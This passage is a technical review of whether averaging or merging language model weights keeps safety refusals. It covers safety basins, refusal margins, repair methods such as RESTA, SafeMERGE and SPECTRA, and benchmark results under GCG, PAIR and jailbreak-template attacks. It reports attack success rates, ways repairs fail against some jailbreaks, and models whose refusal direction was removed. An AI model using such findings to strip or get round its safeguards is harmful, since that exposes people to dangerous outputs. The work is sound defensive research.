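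Peng and colleagues then moved the weights of four aligned models in random directions. These were LLaMA2-7B-chat again, the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA3, and 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Vicuna. They scaled each change to the size of the weights in each layer, so a change of 0.25 adds noise a quarter as large as the weights. All four models stayed about as safe as before within some distance of the original weights, but beyond it safety collapsed almost at once. The team named the safe region a safety basin, the term that Kim and colleagues later used. The basin had a similar shape when the team used a different judge or a different set of harmful requests. It was wider in a 13-billion-parameter version of LLaMA2 than in the 7-billion-parameter one.

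Models outside the basin could still be capable. LLaMA2-7B-chat wrote fluently until the change exceeded about 0.4, well after it had stopped refusing. At −0.25, it solved a simple sum correctly and began a guide to creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it became confused by the same sum but refused to help with the viruses. These are single examples, but they show that a model can lose either its ability or its tendency to refuse without losing the other.

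The size of the basin also depends on the prompt. Peng and colleagues measured it with a score called VISAGE, which averages how far the attack success rate stays below 100% as the weights move in random directions. For an earlier version of Mistral, removing the system prompt (standing instructions to the model) cut the score from 74.1 to 20.8, even though the weights were the same. So a model with a wide basin for blunt requests may not have a wide one for disguised requests.

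### Random directions are a poor guide to averaging

Averaging moves a model towards another specific model, which moving in a random direction almost never does. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) compared random directions with the most damaging direction and the directions of real fine-tuning in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They found basins along random directions, and these were wider in larger models. In the most damaging direction, even a small movement destroyed every ability they tested.

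The fine-tuning directions fell in between, and the training data made a large difference. Moving aligned Qwen2.5-7B towards an official variant trained on similar data had much the same effect as moving it in a random direction. Moving it in the direction of a model fine-tuned on Alpaca, a set of general instructions, gave a narrower safe region. Moving it in the direction of a version fine-tuned for ten steps on harmful examples from AdvBench made refusal collapse quickly. Mathematics, coding and general knowledge stayed intact, so a developer who checked only those abilities would have found no barrier.

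This helps explain why, in *AsFT*, moving an aligned model at right angles to the line between aligned and unaligned weights quickly made it less safe. *AsFT* took that direction from fine-tuning on harmful examples, and what the model learned from them probably matters more than the angle. With billions of weights, nearly every random direction is also almost at right angles to the line, yet Peng and colleagues found that models tolerate a fair amount of random movement. Some later work still measures safety with random movement alone. For example, *Curvature-Aware Safety Restoration In LLMs Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses VISAGE to compare ways of restoring safety to Qwen2.5-7B.

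Chen and colleagues also prove that a basin guarantees some safety in every direction, including the most damaging one. Suppose that a model scores p on a safety test after the addition of random noise of typical size σ to each weight. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance D, the new model with the same noise scores at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − D/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With p = 0.9 and D = σ, the guaranteed score is 61%, and with D = 2σ it is 24%. The guarantee is weak because D combines the changes to all the weights. In a model with 7 billion weights, random noise of size σ on each one adds up to a total distance of about 84,000σ. The model may tolerate all of that in a random direction, but the guarantee covers only a tiny fraction of it. It also applies only to the requests in the safety test.

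The team extends the argument from changed weights to changed inputs, which would connect basins with resistance to jailbreaks. They call this extension heuristic, and it considers only the network's first layer. It covers swaps between almost identical tokens, such as the same word with and without a leading space, but not most changes an attacker could make.

### Existing jailbreaks on changed models

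Peng and colleagues also tested jailbreak prompts made with GCG and PAIR from the public JailbreakBench collection. Only six of these prompts had succeeded against LLaMA2-7B-chat, and four of the six worked when the team tried them, an attack success rate of 66.67%. When the team moved the weights slightly in a random direction, the rate fell sharply for some of the changed models. Jailbreaks made for Vicuna were similarly sensitive to small weight changes.

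The jailbreaks' failure to transfer explains this better than the idea that small changes to the weights, including those from averaging, protect a model. The collection contains prompts already found to work on the original model, so the original starts with an unusually high rate. Suppose that 10% of an attacker's candidate prompts work on any given model, and that which ones work differs at random between models. The attacker tries 1,000 prompts on the original and keeps the 100 that succeed. About ten of those will work on a changed model, so the measured rate falls from 100% to 10%. But the changed model is no safer than the original, because a new search with 1,000 prompts would find about 100 that work on it.

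The test also used only six prompts, so each one changes the rate by almost 17 points, and a fall from 66.67% to zero means that four prompts stopped working. Peng and colleagues say that attackers could build stronger prompts that work on both the aligned model and its changed versions. Their result is therefore little evidence of how an averaged model would hold up against an attacker who can run a new search on it.

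### A worked example of refusal margins

The refusal margin, which is positive when a model leans towards refusing, can also show where on a low-loss line each refusal is lost. Assume, as before, that the margin changes in a straight line with λ. If it is m₀ at λ = 0 and m₁ at λ = 1, it crosses zero at

λ = −m₀/(m₁ − m₀)

Suppose the pre-trained base, at λ = 0, has a margin of −4 on every harmful request. The aligned model, at λ = 1, refuses all three requests in the table, but by different margins.

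| Request | Margin at λ = 1 (aligned model) | Margin at λ = 0.9 | Refusal lost below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | +4 | +3.2 | λ = 0.50 |
| Unfamiliar | +1 | +0.5 | λ = 0.80 |
| Near-successful jailbreak | +0.2 | −0.22 | λ = 0.95 |

At λ = 0.9, a test with plain requests would show almost no change, although the averaged model now leans towards answering the jailbreak. The loss on ordinary text could be flat along the whole line.

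The example also suggests why safety can collapse abruptly. Blunt AdvBench requests are fairly alike, so their margins may cross zero at about the same point. Peng and colleagues had their models always choose the most likely next token, so an answer could change from refusal to compliance as soon as the margin crossed zero. Chen and colleagues similarly found that the probability a model assigned to correct answers changed smoothly as its weights moved, while its success rate stayed flat and then collapsed. They do not think such a cut-off fully explains this, because the models often reworded their answers within the flat region and still got them right.

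Suppose we average an aligned model (λ = 0) with a task fine-tune of it (λ = 1). Fine-tuning lowered the margin on a plain request from +4 to −1 and the margin on a jailbreak from +0.2 to −1, so the fine-tuned model complies with both. Halfway along the line, the margins are +1.5 and −0.4, so the average refuses the plain request again but still answers the jailbreak. Someone who tested only plain requests would conclude that refusal had fully recovered. For the average to refuse the jailbreak too, the fine-tuned model would need less than one-sixth of the weight, which might undo most of what it learned from its task.

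### Where real networks differ

Real margins may not follow a straight line. If refusal fades as quickly as an unshared feature does in Ramé and colleagues' two-layer network, it could disappear sooner than in the table. Peng and colleagues found a flat region near LLaMA2-7B-chat, but they counted refusals and did not measure margins, so their result does not show whether the margin follows a straight line or a curve. It could stay above zero in that region either way.

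The pre-trained base's margin also probably varies between requests, because it depends on how the request is worded and on what usually follows such wording in the training text. A role-play jailbreak could make the base more likely to comply than a blunt request does, which would lower its margin below −4. The average would then stop refusing the jailbreak even sooner.

The margin on a jailbreak built for one exact set of weights may rise as the weights move away from that set, even while the margins on other harmful requests fall.

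The margin also covers only the start of an answer, so two averaged models with the same margin could differ in how much harm they allow.

Small changes to an aligned model's weights can sometimes make it safer. When Peng and colleagues removed Vicuna's system prompt, some versions with slightly and randomly changed weights resisted harmful requests better than Vicuna itself. They suggest this was because Vicuna's training had rarely included examples without a system prompt. An average could therefore be safer than the aligned model on inputs that alignment training covered poorly, although this evidence doesn't come from averaging two models.

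## Whether safety can be averaged layer by layer

The argument that averaging dilutes refusal assumes that every weight gets the same mixing coefficient. A developer could instead give each layer i its own:

(1 − λᵢ)θ₀ᵢ + λᵢθ₁ᵢ

If refusal depends on a few identifiable layers, the developer could keep those layers aligned and average the rest. Lin and colleagues already vary λ across three blocks of a network, but they choose the values by reward rather than refusal. Other researchers look for the directions in weight space that are responsible for safe behaviour and try to restore only those.

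Most of this work is about repairing aligned models after task fine-tuning, and much less is about mixing an aligned model with a less safe predecessor.

### Adding back a safety vector

An early method, RESTA, comes from Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!* It treats the loss of safety as a vector that fine-tuning subtracts from the weights. Let θ_A be the aligned model, τ the useful part of the task training and s a safety vector. The fine-tuned model is then θ_A + τ − cs, where c is the unknown amount of safety lost. Adding γs gives

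θ_A + τ − (c − γ)s

If γ equals c, the damage disappears and the task training keeps its full strength. Plain averaging with the aligned model would shrink both.

To compute s, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained the aligned model on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, then subtracted the resulting unsafe model from the original aligned one. Subtracting the pre-trained base instead would give a poor s, because alignment training also teaches helpfulness. They used γ = 0.5 throughout.

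RESTA was tested on Llama-2-7B-Chat after separate fine-tuning on Chinese, Hindi and English instructions, code and mathematics. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the models gave harmful answers to an average of 22.2% of 550 harmful questions. RESTA reduced this to 4.7%, compared with 2.2% for the aligned model before fine-tuning. The maths score hardly changed (31.4 to 31.8). The 100 questions used to create the safety vector came from the same 550, but RESTA also worked on a separate set, where it reduced the rate from 10.6% to 1.5%.

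All of these tests used fixed prompts, and even the set named AdversarialQA consists of plain AdvBench instructions. A Vietnamese translation of the 550 questions comes closer to testing unfamiliar inputs. For the models fully fine-tuned on Chinese and English instructions, RESTA cut the average rate by 74% on the English questions (31.4% to 8.2%) but by only 47% on the Vietnamese ones (45.5% to 24.1%). The safety vector thus restored less refusal in a language that alignment training had probably covered less well. *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) addresses this problem by swapping or blending parts of models according to how specialised each part is. It reports less harmful answers on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages.

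RESTA may also reduce task performance more than its formula would lead one to expect. When another team rebuilt RESTA with different harmful data, a Qwen-2.5 model's maths score fell from 77.0% to 56.3%, close to the 54.6% it had scored before any maths training. In that model, adding s evidently interfered with τ.

### Merging only some layers

That comparison comes from Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, who restrict the repair to layers that seem to have lost safety. Their method needs two LoRA updates to the same aligned model, one trained on the task and one on harmful prompts with safe answers. For each layer, it then works as follows:

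1. Subtract the pre-trained base's weights from the aligned model's to get V, the change that alignment made.
2. Multiply the task update D by VVᵀ, which keeps mainly the part of D that lies in directions that alignment changed strongly.
3. Calculate ρ, the cosine similarity between D and the result. It is near 1 if the multiplication hardly changes the direction of D.
4. If ρ is below a threshold, replace D with αD + (1 − α)S, where S is the safety update. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

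The best thresholds were between 0.65 and 0.75, and the task update kept 70% or 80% of the weight in merged layers. About half of the updated weight matrices fell below the threshold.

Djuhera and colleagues fine-tuned four models on GSM8K (school mathematics) and PubMedQA (biomedical questions). The table gives the percentage of harmful answers on DirectHarm, a set of harmful requests, followed by task accuracy. "Whole model" is their version of the averaging that Farn and colleagues proposed.

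| Model and task | Harmful: aligned | Fine-tuned | Whole model | SafeMERGE | Task: fine-tuned | Whole model | SafeMERGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, maths | 5.0 | 27.8 | 9.5 | 7.5 | 27.4 | 25.9 | 27.0 |
| Llama-2, medical | 5.0 | 12.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 | 72.6 | 64.5 | 72.2 |
| Llama-3.1, maths | 11.3 | 28.3 | 13.5 | 8.8 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1, medical | 11.3 | 23.5 | 14.2 | 9.1 | 78.8 | 77.4 | 79.0 |
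| Qwen-2, maths | 18.2 | 25.3 | 17.4 | 8.2 | 70.1 | 69.3 | 72.9 |
| Qwen-2, medical | 18.2 | 26.0 | 17.6 | 8.5 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen-2.5, maths | 14.2 | 22.1 | 17.7 | 10.1 | 77.0 | 65.7 | 78.4 |
| Qwen-2.5, medical | 14.2 | 20.2 | 14.9 | 11.1 | 78.8 | 77.6 | 79.5 |

SafeMERGE kept nearly all of the task gain and matched or beat whole-model averaging on safety in every row. Results on HEx-PHI followed the same pattern, with rates of 4.3% to 10.3% after the repair. A second automatic judge agreed closely with the first. Fine-tuning the models on three telecommunications datasets gave similar results.

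In six of the table's eight rows, SafeMERGE was safer than the aligned model itself. Averaging with the aligned model would be unlikely to achieve that, so the extra safety probably comes from S, and the table doesn't show that choosing layers contributed. With 500 safety examples, Qwen-2's harmful rate was 6.8% before any merging, compared with 18.2% for the ordinary aligned model. Whole-model averaging didn't include such a safe model. Djuhera and colleagues also found that raising the threshold, which merges more layers, made models safer but worse at the task. Merging only selected layers therefore protects the task score but gives up some safety.

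Another problem is that ρ ignores the sign of D. Reversing D also reverses VVᵀD, so the cosine stays the same. An update that exactly undid alignment (D = −V) would therefore get the same score as one that repeated it (D = V). ρ measures whether fine-tuning and alignment changed the same directions but cannot detect opposition, although Djuhera and colleagues describe the low-scoring layers as "orthogonal or opposed to the safety direction".

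The evidence for this measure is that choosing layers by Euclidean distance instead worked much worse. With that rule, Llama-3.1 scored 42.1% on maths, below the 73.8% it scored before maths training. A poor choice of layers is unlikely to explain this drop, since merging every layer should still leave a working model. A fairer control would merge the same number of layers chosen at random.

All of the safety tests used fixed prompts. Djuhera and colleagues left out jailbreaks, for much the same reason as Farn and colleagues.

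### Writing the refusal direction back

SPECTRA, the method in *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining*, looks for safety in a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a prompt. The researchers average the aligned model's activations over harmful prompts and subtract the average over harmless ones, which gives a direction. They repeat this at many layers and token positions and keep the direction r that best controls refusal when they remove it or add it.

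They then change a weight matrix W in the fine-tuned model to

W + αrrᵀΠW

where α sets the strength and Π keeps only the output directions that are most active on harmful prompts. If the layer's output was h, it becomes h + α(rᵀΠh)r. A harmful prompt should make rᵀΠh large and push the model towards refusal, while a harmless one should leave h almost unchanged.

Unlike the other repairs, SPECTRA was tested against adaptive jailbreaks. Besides GCG, the tests included GPTFuzz, which mutates existing jailbreak templates, and TAP, in which a language model refines several attack prompts at once. The table gives attack success rates before and after the repair.

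| Fine-tuned model | GCG | GPTFuzz | TAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, medical | 31% → 6% | 8.8% → 0% | 22% → 0% |
| Llama-2, law | 66% → 43% | 15% → 13% | 58% → 0% |
| Llama-2, finance | 62% → 47% | 7.8% → 7.8% | 28% → 0% |
| Gemma-2, medical | 36% → 0% | 68.6% → 7% | 36% → 0% |
| Gemma-2, finance | 66% → 1% | 64.7% → 0% | 8% → 10% |

The gains are large for Gemma-2 but uneven for Llama-2, where GCG attacks on the law and finance models still succeeded for more than 40% of requests. The researchers tuned α and the size of the subspace for each model, so the results may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

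These repairs raised the rate of false refusals on 1,000 harmless instructions by 0.2 percentage points on average, so they did not come from general over-refusal. SafeMERGE raised it by 15 points in the same test, which suggests that some of its low rates of harmful responses come from refusing too much. A competing team ran that comparison and may not have used the best settings for SafeMERGE.

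SPECTRA also gives evidence that the aligned model's refusal direction still works after fine-tuning. On the medical Llama-2, a simpler version without Π cut GCG's success rate from 31% to 4% when it used the aligned model's direction, but only to 25% when it used a direction recalculated from the fine-tuned model. Harmful and harmless prompts had moved closer together along the aligned model's direction but could still be told apart.

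The layer under repair also produced about a quarter less of the refusal signal than the same layer in the aligned model. Almost all of this loss came from weaker inputs from earlier layers, rather than from changes to the layer's own weights. Keeping a layer aligned therefore does not guarantee that it behaves as it did in the aligned model.

### Transplanting parts of an aligned model

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested which weights refusal depends on by copying some of an aligned model's weights into a less safe model with the same architecture. This is an extreme form of layer-by-layer averaging, in which the aligned model's share, λ, is 1 for the copied weights and 0 for the rest. They used two pairs of models, RealSafe-R1-7B with the reasoning model it came from, and Llama-3.1-8B with a safety-tuned version.

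For each test, they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the aligned model refused and its counterpart answered. They then copied either the attention weights, which move information between tokens, or the MLP weights, which process each token's information separately. The table shows the number of refusals out of 30 for each pair.

| Prompts | RealSafe: attention | RealSafe: MLP | Llama: attention | Llama: MLP |
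|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

MLP weights recovered at least 2.7 times as much refusal as attention weights. On a larger set of 100 prompts for RealSafe, the counts were 61 refusals with MLP weights and 8 with attention weights. However, the MLPs hold roughly seven times as many weights as attention in the RealSafe architecture and four times as many in Llama's. The results therefore show that most of the refusal is in the MLPs, but not that it is unusually concentrated there.

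Zong and colleagues next divided the aligned model's MLP weights into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, always choosing the block that gave the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches. In five of the six, refusals dropped at some point as they added more blocks. For RealSafe on TwinPrompt, refusals rose to 24 out of 30 with six blocks and fell to 19 with all seven.

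Some of this drop may be chance. At each step, the search picks the block that scores best on the same 30 prompts, which inflates the scores until only one block is left to add. On the larger set, the final drop was only from 64 to 61.

The single-block results are stronger evidence that the parts interact. On TwinPrompt, copying Llama's eight blocks one at a time produced 3 refusals in total, while copying them together produced 21. For RealSafe's seven blocks, the totals were 25 and 19. On the set of 100 prompts, copying only the MLPs gave 61 refusals and copying only the attention weights gave 8, so at least 31 prompts that the full aligned model refused got no refusal either way. Many refusals thus seem to need both kinds of weights. Scoring each layer separately can't capture these interactions.

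Copying the MLPs also caused over-refusal. The RealSafe hybrid refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, compared with 2 for the attention hybrid. Zong and colleagues had filtered these prompts the same way as the harmful ones, so the rate would be lower on ordinary requests. They did not test jailbreaks.

### Whether safety has its own subspace

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, asked whether any set of weight directions encodes safety but no other learning. For each weight matrix in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they ranked the directions by how much alignment had changed the weights along them. They also ranked the directions of a second update, produced by training the base model only on safe answers.

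Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics or harmful answers, then kept only the part of each update that lay in the top-ranked directions. If these directions were specific to safety, they should contain more of the harmful update than of the maths update. They contained about the same share of each, and no more than random directions did. The top directions did have more effect on both maths accuracy and harmfulness on AdvBench. The researchers conclude that these are directions of general learning.

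Their figures are less symmetrical than this conclusion suggests. On Llama-2-7B, the top half of the directions preserved 60% of the gain in maths accuracy and 52% of the rise in harmfulness, while a random half preserved 50% and 25%. The top directions' advantage over a random half was larger for harm than for maths, and the three Qwen models showed the same tendency. The maths gains were small and the paper reports them to only two decimal places, so this is only weak evidence that safety is partly concentrated.

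The team then trained the models on a mixture of 80% mathematics and 20% harmful answers, and removed the top alignment directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but no faster than when they removed random directions, and maths accuracy fell faster. This is the most direct evidence against repairing a model by filtering out a subspace.

Next, they looked for a safety subspace outside the top alignment directions by measuring how far the main directions of different updates overlap. Let Q₁ and Q₂ hold the main directions of two updates, with k₁ and k₂ directions each. The overlap is

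‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

which is 0 if the two sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Harmful training and alignment change safety in opposite ways, so they should overlap most if safety has its own subspace. The largest overlap was instead between harmful and maths training. That may partly reflect the fact that both updates started from the aligned model and used the same training settings, whereas alignment started from the base.

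A similar comparison of activations gave the same result. Activations from two sets of harmful prompts did not consistently overlap more with each other than with activations from maths problems.

These tests are evidence against a subspace that contains safety and little else, at least among the directions that explain most of an update. The team also repeated the weight tests on individual layers and found none that separated safety from other learning. But the overlap measure can miss a single important direction. If two sets of prompts each need 100 directions and share 99, their overlap is 0.99, and a direction they don't share could still control refusal. Two sets of activations can also spread along the same directions but have different averages. SPECTRA uses that difference in averages, so its success is compatible with these findings.

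### How far the findings conflict

The sharpest conflict is over SafeLoRA, which Djuhera and colleagues tested alongside SafeMERGE. SafeLoRA uses the same V and ρ, but replaces a low-scoring update with its projection onto the alignment directions instead of merging in a safer model. On Llama-3.1, it removed 78% of the harmful answers that maths training had added and lost only 8% of the maths gain. Ponkshe and colleagues' results would lead one to expect these two percentages to be much closer.

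The two teams weakened safety in different ways. Ponkshe and colleagues trained all the weights and taught the models harmful answers, whereas Djuhera and colleagues used harmless data and made low-rank changes to part of the attention weights. A loss of safety may be easier to separate from the task when it is a side effect of training than when the model learns harmful behaviour alongside the task. But SafeLoRA was unreliable even with harmless data. On Qwen-2 after maths training, it reduced the harmful rate only from 25.3% to 22.3%.

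SafeMERGE itself conflicts less with Ponkshe and colleagues' subspace study, because its safety comes from a specially trained partner model. Mixing in some of that model could work even if V gives little information about which layers need it. The study's results, like the symmetry of ρ, cast more doubt on the explanation of why SafeMERGE works than on its measured effect.

Djuhera and colleagues' fine-tuning results also limit what a developer can infer from the transplant study. They trained only attention's query and value matrices and left every MLP unchanged from the aligned model, yet Llama-2's harmful rate rose from 5.0% to 27.8%. The MLPs may hold most of what a model needs to refuse, but changes to attention alone can stop it from refusing.

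This matters most for averaging an aligned model with its pre-trained base. Keeping the aligned MLPs and averaging only the attention weights would probably preserve more refusals than averaging all the weights. In the transplant study, though, a model with the aligned MLPs but none of the aligned attention weights refused only 61 of the 100 prompts that the full aligned model refused. None of these studies tested partly aligned attention weights, or whether the remaining refusals would resist a jailbreak.

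## Whether refusal on standard prompts predicts resistance to jailbreaks

Most evidence that averaging preserves or restores safety, including Farn and colleagues', comes from tests that use plain, fixed prompts, which may reveal little about resistance to jailbreaks. However, *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) lists resistance to jailbreaks among the benefits of weight averaging, though one of the three works it cites for this is Croce and colleagues' study of image classifiers.

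Ma and colleagues built a benchmark, SkillSafe-Bench, to test whether safety on plain requests carries over to jailbreaks. They gave the same merged models the same harmful requests with and without an attack.

### The 120 merged models

The team started from the aligned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and added one of two task vectors to each. The first came from training the model on maths problems, and the second from a public "uncensored" version of the model with its refusal direction removed. They used four merging methods and five values of λ from 0.2 to 1.0, which made 120 merged models (3 × 2 × 4 × 5).

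Here λ = 0 is the aligned model and, under plain averaging, λ = 1 is the fine-tuned one. None of the merges includes a pre-trained base model. The uncensored model is the closest substitute because it has lost much of its tendency to refuse.

The plain test used 400 requests from HarmBench, a public collection that covers subjects such as cybercrime, weapons, harassment and copyright. The main attack, GCG, takes about three and a half minutes per request, so the team ran it on a random 50 of the 400 requests and on only some of the merges. An answer counted as harmful only if both classifiers, HarmBench's own and Llama Guard 3, flagged it. This rule matched the team's own labels on 84 of 100 answers.

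On the 400 plain requests, the aligned models had attack success rates of 19.5% (Qwen), 17.0% (Llama) and 48.3% (Mistral). The maths vector lowered Qwen's rate to between 8% and 18% and Llama's to between 6% and 8%, but raised Mistral's to between 50% and 67%. The uncensored vector raised all three rates, to as much as 61% for Qwen, 55% for Llama and 65% for Mistral.

The merging method made little difference. For any model, vector and λ, the four methods' rates were within 3.5 points of each other. With a single task vector, linear averaging and task arithmetic should give the same weights, but their rates differed by up to 2.6 points. Differences of this size are therefore probably noise.

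### The same models under attack

The table gives the percentage of the 50 requests that succeeded, first as plain requests and then under GCG. All the merges in it used task arithmetic.

| Model and added vector | λ = 0 | λ = 0.2 | λ = 0.6 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 24 → 48 | 24 → 38 | 10 → 28 | 12 → 36 |
| Qwen, uncensored | 24 → 48 | 30 → 40 | 52 → 54 | 66 → 58 |
| Llama, maths | 20 → 22 | 8 → 6 | 6 → 12 | 4 → 10 |
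| Llama, uncensored | 20 → 22 | 24 → 30 | 30 → 34 | 42 → 34 |
| Mistral, maths | 50 → 50 | 54 → 58 | 64 → 54 | 58 → 56 |
| Mistral, uncensored | 50 → 50 | 52 → 66 | 58 → 68 | 68 → 60 |

The aligned Qwen and Llama models look about equally safe on plain requests, but the GCG jailbreak attack doubled Qwen's rate of harmful responses and barely changed Llama's. The rate for Qwen's maths merges rose from 10–24% on plain requests to 28–38% under attack, while Llama's stayed at or below 12%. With five times as many GCG steps, Qwen's maths merges reached 40% and Llama's remained at 12%.

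The increase for Qwen is unlikely to be due to chance. At λ = 0.6, eight requests that the maths merge had resisted in plain form succeeded under GCG, and no request changed the other way. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a result this one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. The team did not correct for having tested 21 models, but the gap also appeared when they pooled the maths merges.

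GCG sometimes lowered the rate, as with the fully uncensored Qwen (66% to 58%), probably because the attack disrupted answers the model would have given anyway. An attacker could skip GCG when asking such a model, so the higher of the two rates is a better guide to its safety.

### Whether averaging caused the weakness

Qwen's aligned model already had this weakness before any merging, so averaging did not create it. Its rate under GCG was 48%, higher than that of any of the maths merges. A developer who tested only the merges might wrongly blame averaging for the vulnerability.

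The maths merges even seem to have gained some resistance. For Qwen under GCG, the aligned model had a rate of 48% and the maths fine-tune 36%, so a proportional mix at λ = 0.6 would have 0.4 × 48 + 0.6 × 36 = 40.8%. The averaged model had 28%, which is better than the mix or either model alone. This resembles what Wortsman and colleagues found with image classifiers, but with only 50 requests, a measured rate of 28% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 42%.

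The two classifiers used as judges also account for much of the apparent safety gain. Thirteen of the 50 requests ask the model to reproduce copyrighted text. The classifiers flagged 21% of the answers to these requests as harmful, but HarmBench's official check, which looks for text copied word for word, flagged none. Ma and colleagues found that most of the apparent gain from the maths vector came from these answers, which the classifiers judged more leniently after merging. Removing the copyright requests also made the weakness clearer, as the average gap between plain requests and GCG for Qwen's maths merges rose from 17 points to 25.

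The uncensored rows better show what happens when an aligned model takes on weights that favour compliance. With a fifth of the uncensored change (λ = 0.2), the plain rate rose by 2 to 6 points. Under GCG, it rose by 8 points for Llama and 16 for Mistral, but fell by 8 for Qwen. Llama and Mistral thus fit the prediction that averaging weakens resistance to jailbreaks before it weakens plain refusals, although a change of 8 points is only four requests.

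The same rows also show how well averaging repairs a damaged model. Suppose a developer starts with the fully uncensored model (λ = 1) and averages it with its aligned parent to reach λ = 0.2. The plain rate falls by 36 points for Qwen, 18 for Llama and 16 for Mistral. If the attacker can use either plain requests or GCG, whichever works better, the rate falls by only 26, 12 and 2 points. Averaging restored plain refusals more fully than resistance to an attacker. For Mistral, it restored almost no resistance, though the aligned model had little to begin with.

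### Other attacks and other models

The team repeated the comparison using six public jailbreak templates on every request. Qwen's maths merges answered harmfully 66–76% of the time and Llama's 22–24%. The unmerged, aligned Qwen did so 76% of the time, so there is little evidence from this attack that its maths merges were safer. PAIR, which the team ran with a weak attacking model, produced harmful answers less often, but the rate was still higher for Qwen (16%) than for Llama (8%).

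The attack is not adaptive, because it uses the same templates for every model. One template alone succeeded on 74% of the requests to Qwen's maths merge at λ = 0.6, so a fixed-prompt test that included it would have exposed the weakness. The plain tests missed it not only because their prompts were fixed but also because they used no jailbreak templates.

Ma and colleagues then tested three more aligned models and their merges at λ = 0.6. The table gives attack success rates in percent. The plain column covers all 400 requests, and the other columns cover the sample of 50.

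| Model | Plain | Templates | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, aligned | 8 | 54 | 20 |
| with maths | 14 | 70 | 10 |
| with uncensored | 28 | 70 | not run |
| Phi-4-mini, aligned | 12 | 16 | 28 |
| with maths | 14 | 14 | 32 |
| with uncensored | 42 | 72 | not run |
| Gemma-2-9B, aligned | 2 | 64 | 0 |
| with maths | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| with uncensored | 14 | 58 | not run |

Gemma was the safest of the six aligned models on plain requests, but the templates worked on it almost two-thirds of the time. GCG almost never worked on it, so a developer who tested only with GCG would have missed this weakness. Phi-4-mini was more vulnerable to GCG than to the templates.

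Phi-4-mini is also the clearest case of averaging removing resistance to jailbreaks. Adding the uncensored vector raised its rate on plain prompts by 30 points and its rate on jailbreak templates by 56. Most of the templates already worked on the aligned Gemma and Qwen2.5-14B, so those models had much less resistance to lose.

### How much the plain tests predict

Ma and colleagues had planned to report a general gap between plain and adaptive tests only if it averaged more than 15 points. The mean gap was about 20 points for Qwen and its maths merges, 3 for Llama and its maths merges, and 1 for Mistral. They therefore dropped the general claim and reported instead that plain tests do not predict robustness to adaptive attacks.

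That conclusion is too strong for GCG. Across the 21 separate models in the first table, the plain and GCG rates correlate at 0.89, because models that answer many plain requests also answer many under attack. A high plain rate is therefore good evidence that a model is unsafe, but a low one is much less informative. For example, Qwen's maths merge at λ = 0.6 had a plain rate of 10% and a GCG rate of 28%, while Llama's at λ = 0.2 had a plain rate of 8% and a GCG rate of 6%.

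Among the three extra aligned models, those with lower rates on the plain tests had higher rates under the template attack. Gemma had the lowest plain rate and the highest template rate, and Phi-4-mini had the reverse. With only three models, this pattern could easily be chance, but Gemma's result shows that a very low plain rate doesn't prove resistance.

### A repair that helps against only one attack

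Ma and colleagues also tried to remove the harmful part of a task vector before adding it. They compared an aligned model with its uncensored version to find the weight directions that had changed most, then used a projection P to isolate the part of the task vector τ that lay in those directions. Their method, SubSafe-Merge, forms

θ_A + λ(τ − Pτ)

where θ_A is the aligned model. They compared it with a version of SafeMERGE that drops the whole update to a weight matrix if too much of it lies in those directions. The table shows the results for Qwen with the uncensored vector at λ = 0.6.

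| Qwen model | Plain | GCG | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 19.5 | 48 | 76 |
| Uncensored vector added | 46.0 | 54 | 72 |
| SubSafe-Merge | 18.2 | 36 | 76 |
| SafeMERGE version | 16.5 | 24 | 74 |

Both repairs restored refusals on standard prompts, and maths accuracy stayed at about 80%. The SafeMERGE version appears twice as robust as the aligned model when judged on GCG alone, but the templates worked on it as often as before. The repair therefore probably made GCG's search harder without making the model harder to jailbreak in general.

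How well SubSafe-Merge works also depends on how the unsafe model lost its refusals. Ma and colleagues tested an uncensored Qwen made by fine-tuning rather than by removing a direction. Only about 0.1% of its task vector, measured by squared length, lay in the directions that SubSafe-Merge removes. Merging it raised Qwen's plain rate to 47% and its GCG rate to 62%, and SubSafe-Merge lowered these only to 45% and 60%. This agrees with Ponkshe and colleagues' finding that no single set of weight directions contains safety and little else.

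### Refusal without recognition

A merged model can also resist jailbreaks by refusing too much. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) looked for this in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*. They trained one version of Gemma-3-1B on the CARES dataset to rate the harm of medical prompts on a four-level scale, and another on WildJailbreak to refuse jailbreaks, then merged the two with equal weights.

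| Model | Correct harm rating | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned Gemma-3-1B | 0.3% | 28.7% | 92.9% |
| Trained to rate harm | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100.0% |
| Trained to refuse | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Linear average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| SLERP | 12.9% | 81.2% | 80.5% |
| TIES | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
| DARE-TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

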